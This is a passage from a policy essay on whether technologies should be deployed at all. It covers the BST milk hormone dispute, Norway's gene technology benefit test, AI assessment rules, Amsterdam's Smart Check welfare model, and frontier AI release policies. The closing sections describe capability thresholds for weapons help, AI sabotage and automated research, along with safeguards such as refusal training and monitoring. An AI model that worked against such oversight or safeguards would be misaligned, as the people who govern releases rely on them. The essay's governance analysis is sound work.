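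The evidence therefore supports a presumption against such systems better than it supports a ban. Wang and colleagues propose treating any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws, and they supply 27 questions to answer. How much justification they demand depends on the stakes, whether the system hands out an opportunity or a burden, whether a government runs it, and how much choice people have. Housing applicants, for example, may have little choice. Raji and colleagues quote an estimate that nine out of ten American landlords receive automated screening reports.

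Alternatives also matter. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. The housing association has better options, such as a plain income rule or a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. The lottery would at least keep the same families from losing every time. On these facts, the association should not use the program to refuse people. A trial that uses the program to offer debt advice might deserve conditional approval if the association also tests whom the advice helps.

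### The fourth hurdle and the milk hormone

Regulators usually license veterinary medicines on safety, quality and efficacy. A fourth hurdle is a further test of social need or benefit. European governments argued about adding one during a long dispute over bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that cows produce naturally. Companies had learned to manufacture BST, and injecting cows with it made them give more milk.

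Hansard (1989), the official record of British parliamentary debates, contains much of the argument. David Curry, a junior agriculture minister, agreed that people could reasonably worry about the effects on small farms and on consumers' trust in milk. But he wanted politicians to deal with those worries through farm policy rather than licensing. He said that forecasts of the effects quickly became subjective and that, as far as he knew, nobody had managed to formulate a fourth test with agreed, objective standards. He also said that companies would stop investing unless they knew they could sell a safe product.

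Ron Davies, who opposed BST for Labour, replied that European ministers were going to refuse it for social and economic reasons whatever the scientists found. He said the other 11 governments had already disagreed with Britain that June. If he was right, companies would face an unwritten fourth hurdle anyway. Davies quoted Lord Plumb, a former president of the European Parliament, who expected the test to become part of licensing and wanted it to be as close to scientific evidence as possible.

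Davies was largely right about what followed. The European Community introduced a moratorium in 1990, as Hansard (1996) records, although the European Commission accepted that the milk posed no risk to people. Ministers extended the moratorium through 1993. The trade news service BioWorld reported that they relied on a Commission study of economic effects, which warned that more milk might conflict with the Community's farm policy and that shoppers might buy less milk. The European Union's veterinary medicines committee approved Monsanto's version of the hormone in 1993, according to BioWorld, but ministers extended the moratorium again, to the end of 1999. Britain voted against the extension, and its government repeated that the marketplace should decide whether BST had a role (Hansard, 1995).

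The stated reason for the ban then changed. Reuters (1999) reported that in October 1999 the Commission proposed renewing it on grounds of animal welfare, citing scientific advice. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the placing on the market* of BST did not apply to dairy imports from other countries.

The delay gave scientists time to find a welfare problem, but that does not vindicate a test of need, because regulators already examined animal welfare as part of the ordinary licence. The dispute is better evidence of how not to run such a test, since for most of a decade no one told the manufacturers what evidence of benefit would be enough. A Monsanto spokesman complained to BioWorld that banning a product to protect small farms would make European regulation even less predictable and drive investment abroad. He had an obvious interest in the outcome,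 but an unwritten criterion does make regulation unpredictable.

### Norway's test of benefit to society

Norway's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) allows the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. The authorities must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development. The Act's statement of purpose adds that the use of such organisms must be ethically justifiable.

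Norwegian government regulations that took effect in 2006 turn this into a checklist for applicants. The questions include whether there is a demand or need for the product, whether it will help solve a social problem, whether it is significantly better than similar products on the market, and whether more suitable alternatives exist. Other items cover jobs, effects on poor countries and the population's moral views. Applicants are supposed to discuss all the relevant questions, but the regulations set no threshold for approval.

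Norway takes part in the European single market, so a product that the European Union has approved under its general directive on releasing genetically modified organisms may be sold in Norway unless the government objects. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment decided nine such cases in a royal decree, *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition against the placing on the market* (2017). The ministry allowed five carnations with altered petal colours. It banned three types of oilseed rape, mainly because seeds could spill during transport and spread, a risk it called low but not insignificant.

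The ninth product was maize line 1507, for animal feed and industrial use. Norway's environment agency had recommended allowing it, and the ministry agreed with the agency that the maize posed no increased risk in Norway. But 15 of 19 members of the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, which advises the government, had recommended a ban. Farmers abroad could spray this maize with glufosinate ammonium, a weedkiller that Norway had withdrawn from its own market in 2008 because of its effects on health and the environment. The ministry decided that the ethical objections alone justified a ban. It added that the maize had no special benefit for Norwegian users and that it knew of nobody in Norway who wanted it.

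The Board reviewed the Act's record in Bioteknologirådet's *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026); Bioteknologirådet is its Norwegian name. These decisions show how much depended on the type of product and the legal route:

| Product | Decision | Part played by the benefit and ethics test |
|---|---|---|
| Five carnations, 2017 | Allowed | The ministry saw no reason to object |
| Maize 1507, 2017 | Banned | Ethical grounds alone decided the case |
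| Three types of oilseed rape, 2017 | Banned | Secondary to environmental risk |
| Oil from modified rape for fish feed, 2023 | Approved | None, because food law covers processed products |
| Field trial of a blight-resistant potato, 2026 | Approved | None, because of a change in the law |

According to the Board, only six carnation lines are now approved for sale under the Act. Maize 1507 is the only product that the authorities have banned solely because of the extra criteria, and they have never used those criteria in a product's favour. The drafters had intended the criteria to count for a product as well as against it, so that a large benefit could outweigh a small risk. But Norway's agreement with the European Union lets it be stricter than the Union and leaves it very little room to be more lenient.

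The test alone does not explain why Norway has almost no modified organisms. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (2019) attributed this both to how few applications met the Act's requirements and to low interest among Norwegian producers and consumers. Low demand does seem to matter, because the fish-feed oil never faced the test and, as far as the Board knows, no feed producer has used it. The European Union has no comparable test and still approved only 45 field trials of modified plants from 2015 to 2022, while the United States approves more than 1,000 a year.

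Norway has since narrowed the test. In 2023, an expert committee appointed by the Norwegian government unanimously supported assessing sustainability, benefit and ethics, though it split over how to regulate gene editing. In 2025 the government proposed dropping the assessment for some trials to encourage research, in *Endringer i genteknologiloven* ("Amendments to the Gene Technology Act"). The parliament, Stortinget, agreed in *Lovvedtak 63* (2025). Officials can no longer apply the criteria to trials of medicines in people, and may skip them for field trials. The potato trial was the first field trial of a modified organism to win approval in the Act's 33 years. The same amendment lets officials give conditional approval on somewhat less safety evidence if a product meets an especially large need that nothing else can meet, so need can now help an applicant.

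In 2026, 10 of the Board's 15 members wanted to abolish the extra criteria for products too, and 5 wanted to keep them. All 15 agreed that if the criteria stay, they need clearer definitions and more realistic demands for evidence.

### The case for a need test

The argument for requiring a test of need can be put like this:

1. A system can harm people other than its buyer, so a willing buyer does not show that it is worth having.
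2. People can judge a system's benefits and alternatives well enough in advance to improve the decision.
3. A public body may refuse a system that has passed its safety tests if the benefit does not justify the harm that remains.
4. The system has a purpose definite enough to judge.
5. A public body should therefore examine purpose, need and alternatives before deployment.

Critics of the first premise say that buyers reveal need better than any panel does, because buyers know their own circumstances and spend their own money, while a panel risks nothing. "Need" is also hard to define. Baumer and Silberman quote a World Bank official who thought its meaning fairly clear for the starving but asked what it meant for a family with two cars and three televisions. The critics are right about carnations. No panel has to decide whether they are needed, because someone who dislikes the colour can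 buy another flower.

The tenant program is different because the landlord pays for it and the applicants bear the mistakes. Its sales would show that landlords want it, but not whether it does more good than harm. The first premise therefore holds only for systems with substantial effects on outsiders. Lack of demand is also a weak reason for a ban, because if nobody in Norway wanted maize 1507, it would not have sold there anyway. A need test is most useful when buyers want a product and some of the harm falls on other people.

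Curry's complaint that forecasts of social effects are largely guesswork applies to the second premise. Benefits can be especially hard to foresee because people find uses that the inventor never considered. It can also be a mistake to reject a trial because its benefit is unlikely. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a benefit worth $30 million. The benefit is unlikely, but its expected value is $3 million, so the trial is worth running.

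This is a good argument against demanding proof of need before research, and it supports Norway's decision to exempt trials. It is weaker at later stages. By the time the housing association considers buying the program, it can find out how many tenants default, what a default costs and whether telephone calls work. Regulators' forecasts of harm are also uncertain, but they still use safety tests. They can approve a product for a limited time and review it later, as Norway does by limiting first approvals for sale to ten years.

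The third premise can be criticized as paternalistic because it restricts people for their own good. Adults can reasonably resent a committee that decides they don't need something they want. If a safe writing assistant affects only the people who choose to use it, the fact that they could manage without it is a poor reason to forbid it. Refusal can also deprive people of something they badly need. Without the skin cancer program, for example, some patients in the remote district would miss a referral.

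But stopping a landlord from using the tenant program is not paternalistic, because the ban is meant to protect the applicants. The BST moratorium was partly meant to protect small farmers from competition, which people can criticise as protectionism but not as paternalism. Norway's maize ban raises a different problem. The ministry appealed to the moral views of the population, so a majority could in principle keep out a product simply because it disapproved. The ministry also cited harm to people abroad who were exposed to the weedkiller, but if no Norwegian was going to buy the maize, the ban can hardly have reduced that exposure. The third premise is safest when a public body can name the people it is protecting and explain how refusal would help them.

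### A model with no single purpose

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend for general-purpose AI. A tenant program has a purpose that an association can examine, but the same chatbot may translate a letter, write software, tutor a child and help a criminal draft a fraudulent email. A panel that asked whether society needs the chatbot would be asking about thousands of activities at once. Even checking whether it works is harder. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that because representative tests are difficult to design, it is hard to say anything definite about how well such systems function.

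One reply is to judge classes of use. If a landlord asks the chatbot to score applicants by their risk of default, all seven objections to the tenant program apply, even though the chatbot can also translate letters. Legal bans on particular uses of AI already work this way. But someone has to be able to enforce the judgment. A developer can monitor use on its own servers, though it may miss some landlords. It can't monitor use by people who have downloaded the weights. Judging each class of use separately also leaves out harms that come from the model's general abilities or from the total number of uses.

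Another option is to judge a new model by what it adds to the models people can already use. The Norwegian checklist includes a similar test in its question about whether a product is significantly better than others like it. A panel can examine which useful and harmful tasks the new model can do that existing models can't. If the useful gains are small and the model makes a serious attack much easier, the case for release is poor even though the model has many good uses, because people can already use existing models for nearly all of them.

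The weakness of this method is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose an amateur attacker has a 1% chance of success with help from today's best model, and each new model adds half a percentage point. A panel that compares each model only with the one before might approve ten in a row, and the chance would reach 6%. The panel would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well. Competitors' models can also make approval easier, since any developer can say that a rival's model is already nearly as dangerous.

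A panel could also leave the model's purpose aside and judge the mode of release. It would ask what downloadable weights offer that access through the developer's servers does not. Some hospitals may need to run a model on their own machines to keep records private, and some researchers may need to study its internals. Because these purposes are specific, the panel can look for other ways to serve them, such as giving the weights only to vetted institutions. It can then compare the extra benefit of downloadable weights with the extra harm, taking into account that nobody can recall them. This is probably the easiest of the three judgments, but it assumes that the developer will release the model in some form.

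A panel could combine the methods, because they apply to different decisions. It could use the increment to decide whether a model should be released, the mode of release to decide how, and the class of use to decide what a landlord may do with it. The methods are less useful for deciding whether to train a model, because at that point its developer can only estimate what it will add and does not yet know most of its uses.

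## Deployment decisions in existing AI assessment rules

Several governments and research groups have written rules or tools for particular AI applications that include a step where an organisation considers not going ahead. They differ in who decides and in whether a decision not to go ahead is binding. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate European code of practice.

### NIST's go/no-go decision

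The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and setting, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers responding to the risks.

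During mapping, an organisation documents the system's purpose and business value, its potential benefits and costs, whom it will affect, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It should then know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to build or use the system. Under "manage", the organisation should make a second decision, determining whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed (item 1.1). It should also consider viable alternatives without AI (item 2.1).

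The first decision is more valuable because it comes before the organisation has spent so much that finishing even a bad project makes sense. But NIST also says that the framework's actions are not a checklist or necessarily a sequence, and that organisations may choose which parts to apply. A company can therefore skip the early decision and still say it uses the framework.

NIST gives more detail in the *Map* chapter of its online companion, the Playbook. It suggests looking for more trustworthy alternatives, including ones that need no technology. It also suggests setting a level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, and considering a "no-go" if the risks are too difficult to map. For further reading on when not to deploy, it lists the Barcelona conference discussion by Barocas and colleagues.

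According to the Playbook, go/no-go decisions should be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. That is hard to achieve when executives decide on their own company's product. The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, so the welfare office that planned to stop payments could record that it accepts 950 wrongful stoppages, and nothing in the framework would prevent it from going ahead. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

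### Instructions to US agencies

US federal agencies have had firmer instructions. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees them, issued memorandum M-24-10 on AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had to assess the purpose, expected benefit and risks of each such use. If an agency couldn't quantify the benefit, it was supposed to explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it was not supposed to use the AI. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for such AI or stop using it, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

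The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aimed to speed up adoption. The new memo merged the two categories of AI into one, called "high-impact", and dropped some requirements, including the one to let people opt out in favour of a human decision. It still required agencies to assess a system's purpose and expected benefit, and to stop using a system that did not meet the minimum practices. Agencies had a year to comply. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations.

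A "no" under these memos had real consequences, but it was much more likely to result from a missing safeguard than from a weak case for the system. Anyone can check whether an agency tested a system before using it, but the agency that wanted the system judged for itself whether the benefits "meaningfully" outweighed the risks.

### Rights assessments in Europe

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA in 2024. The method covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first stage examines the system in its setting and includes an initial judgement of whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem. Later stages involve consulting affected people, rating the likely harms and planning how to reduce them. The method is only guidance, so governments and companies do not have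 to use it.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These organisations must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

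The welfare office that planned to stop payments could answer all of this by reporting that the program screens 10,000 forms, that 950 households could lose income by mistake, that a clerk reviews complaints, and that the office restores payments after a successful complaint. It would then send the results to a supervisory authority. Article 27 doesn't require the office to compare its plan with telephoning people, or specify how bad the results would have to be for the office to drop the program.

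Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025), in *Governing AI Through Assessment*, compare Article 27 with technology assessment, the older practice of studying a technology's wider consequences. They conclude that the article does not require any test of whether society has good reason to pursue a system's purpose. They also note that the assessment probably comes after development, when the organisation using the system can do little to change its design.

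The European Parliament had wanted organisations to involve representatives of affected groups "to best extent possible", including equality bodies and consumer protection agencies. Masai and colleagues report that legislators dropped this requirement from the final text. Civil society groups complained that they had lost their only legally binding way to contribute. Masai and colleagues also report that legislators limited the assessment duty to certain organisations, whereas Parliament had wanted it to cover everyone using a high-risk system. The Act provides for a standard questionnaire to make compliance easier, but several legal scholars fear that it will turn the assessment into box-ticking.

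Masai and colleagues see a deeper problem in treating rights as risks. An assessor who rates harms by likelihood and severity can accept a risk because safeguards have made it unlikely or because the benefits seem large enough. On another view, rights must never be violated. If the program wrongly stops payments to one household in a thousand, an assessor might rate the harm as rare, but that household has still lost its income. The risk approach does have the practical advantage of allowing some mistakes. Almost every public service makes them, so a rule that forbade all mistakes would rule out the welfare office as well as the program.

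There is no record yet of how Article 27 works in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Purposes that the law rejects

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety uses. The ban on inferring emotions applies no matter how accurate the system is.

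The EU AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban came with the Digital Omnibus and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. "Not yet" would be the wrong verdict on a nudification app, because better performance makes the images more convincing and so more harmful to the people in them.

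Bans work well for purposes that hardly anyone will defend, but less well for those that most people accept in some form, such as preventing welfare fraud. Masai and colleagues note that the prohibited category is narrow, which leaves a broad range of risky uses acceptable. For these uses, the decision to deploy falls mostly to the companies that make the systems and the organisations that use them. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI may lead to more bans, since it commits the countries that join to consider whether particular uses need a moratorium or a ban.

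### Two tools for project teams

Kawakami and colleagues wrote the *Situate AI Guidebook* for public agencies that have an idea for an AI system but have not committed to it. It contains 132 questions about goals, society and law, data, and the organisation itself. Staff discuss them and recommend whether to proceed and under what conditions. The questions include what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could solve it, and what new problems the tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. Kawakami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because they did not want the discussion to become a compliance exercise.

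They developed the questions between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four US agencies and three advocacy groups. The participants were 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each person first suggested questions without seeing anyone else's, then commented on the questions collected so far. One agency analyst worried about an "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement".

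This process is good evidence that the questions matter to the people who would discuss them. But it does not show that the guidebook changes decisions, because the agencies had only planned to try it when the study came out. Four of the 19 agencies that the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and these four may have been unusually willing to question their own projects. The advocates helped write the questions, but the guidebook is for agency staff, so the people a system would affect join the discussion only if the agency invites them.

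Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose that outside assessors interview everyone from executives to affected people, collect documents, and rate each stage of an AI project on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the first stage, value proposition, the assessors consider whether using AI would be a net benefit over the status quo. One measure in this stage is how well the system fits the organisation's work, and a system gets the lowest rating on it if existing practice is better in every relevant respect.

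The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first was a large company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the project, with little evidence that it was feasible, because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI. The tool's designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, one of whom would have to use the system and wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing, but had no way to find out.

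Kim and colleagues conclude that outside assessment would be most valuable at the start of a project. That seems right for the tagging tool, though flaws are easier to find in a project that has already failed. The researchers used the tagging interviews to design the rating scale, so that case was not an independent test of it. They did not interview anyone affected by the systems or examine either system's data or results.

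The method was then presented to six specialists, who mostly found it usable, but one said it was less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assessment. The final grade measures how closely a project follows good practice, not whether it should exist. Part of the funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

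### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Who decides | When | Is need considered? | Does a "no" bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The organisation | After mapping and again after testing | Yes, with non-AI alternatives | Only if the organisation chooses |
| US memo of 2024 | The agency | Before use, and by December 2024 for existing systems | Yes, with some comparison of alternatives | Yes for missing safeguards, apart from waivers and extensions |
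| US memo of 2025 | The agency | Before use, and within a year for existing systems | Purpose and expected benefit | Yes for missing safeguards, apart from waivers |
| HUDERIA | The government or company using it | Early, with later reviews | Whether AI is an appropriate solution | No |
| Article 27 | The organisation using the system | Before first use | No | No |
| AI Act bans | Legislators | Before anyone proposes a particular system | Legislators have already rejected the purpose | Yes |
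| Situate AI Guidebook | Agency staff recommend | Before development or adoption | Yes | No |
| Third-party assurance | Outsiders assess and the organisation decides | Any stage, preferably the first | Whether AI improves on the status quo | No |

The instruments that cover need and alternatives most thoroughly are voluntary, partly because need is hard to define well enough to enforce, as Norway found with its gene technology law. Because they are voluntary, an organisation determined to proceed can usually do so. Every instrument except the bans also leaves the decision with the organisation that wants the system.

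### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Ordinarily a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing the model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find a larger share of errors. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

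The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments, which it listed in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register.

#### Making the model fair

Amsterdam decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of people in every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes figures showing that this choice determined which group the original model was considered unfair to. The model flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. By the city's standard, it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants.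 But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so the model was unfair to Dutch applicants if fairness means that flags are wrong equally often in every group.

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers nearly eliminated this gap by changing the weight given to past cases in training. However, the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and full-time parents fared even worse relative to other applicants.

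The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which developers of such systems rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### The welfare recipients' objection

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, objected before the city had any of these results. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer variables and excluded age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

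The 3% figure is not decisive, because caseworkers already screened every application and the model looked for mistakes as well as fraud. The advocates' argument about alternatives was stronger. They wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

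The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Elected city council members heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. On a page about citizen participation, Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm. The Participation Council did give valuable input on the variables, but its main request was that the city not use an algorithm.

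Amsterdam has since replaced the council with another advisory body. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), a municipal decision on the new body's membership, gives clients or their representatives at least six of up to twelve seats.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which reversed the pattern in the first tests.

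The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the other results. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by requiring a higher risk score. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain than the excess flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so it is not surprising that the model flagged too many.

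In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

The Participation Council had opposed deploying the system regardless of its test results, while the project team's answer was "not yet". Groot Wassink stopped the system because it had performed badly, which left open whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all. If the pilot had gone well, Amsterdam would probably have kept the model despite the Participation Council's objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the many protocols had obscured political questions such as what kind of profiling is justified.

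The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague thought it could have hired more people to talk to residents instead. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers whose screening was also biased. The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to fix their screening, but not to use a model that did no better. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

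## How the release of frontier models is decided now

The companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. An early example is GPT-2, which produced unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

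OpenAI was improvising, since it had published no rule for how much misuse would stop the next stage. Large developers have since written policies that connect test results to decisions, usually through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

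Each ability has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

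A new frontier model goes through these steps before release:

1. Staff run automated tests. They choose in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies.
3. If the model is High, staff prepare safeguards and report on how well they work. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, or give access only to trusted customers.
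4. The group recommends what to do.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified them.

In the fourth step, the group can recommend deployment ("yes"), ask for more evidence about the safeguards ("not yet"), or recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards ("yes, with conditions"). The options don't include a plain "no", although the chief executive can still refuse to release a model for any reason.

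The group has little independence because the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it. OpenAI says it will use outside testers for some models when feasible. The process does not formally consider a model's benefits or the need for it, so OpenAI can release a model that crosses no threshold without explaining what it is for.

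If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon and the other developer's blocked 50, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 60 and still be more protective. The main obstacle would be OpenAI's own judgment about the overall risk.

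### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter as written. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused might only let careless ones set the pace.

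Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons, with one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth concerns automated research. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts this threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

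Doubled progress means two years of progress happen in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not by 18.

Anthropic has found this kind of threshold hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It redefined the current threshold in April and again in July. In November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A company that can redefine a threshold shortly before reaching it has a weaker commitment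 than one with a fixed threshold, even if the changes are honest attempts to clarify it.

For a model that crosses a threshold, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make, rather than a fixed list of safeguards. The developer might need, for example, a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse, including programs that block dangerous requests.

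Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The report must state how much risk remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's policy therefore takes benefits into account, unlike OpenAI's. But Anthropic judges the benefits of its own products, and it does not have to show that anyone needs a model or that no safer alternative would suffice.

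The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps oversee the company.

If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust have to approve the report themselves. Anthropic also has to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain what benefit, if any, comes from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier. Explaining the benefit is close to asking whether the model should exist, but Anthropic only has to do it when the industry's overall risk is already high.

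Outside reviewers can criticise a risk report but can't veto a release. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer if the report covers models past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic does not yet promise to wait for their comments.

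Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model has good safety measures and that Anthropic's own are worse. Neither promise covers the harder case, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. There, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

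| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can the board do? | Reverse the decision | Withhold approval, along with the trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Does benefit count? | Not formally | Yes, as the company judges it |
| Must anyone show a need? | No | No |
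| Must an outside body consent? | No | No, apart from the trust in that one case |
| Can a rival's release loosen the bar? | Yes, under three conditions | Yes, if the board and the trust approve |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. In the February 2025 version, it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

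### A model reaches the Critical threshold

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it said that its upcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cyberattacks, and that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also paused work on Astra.

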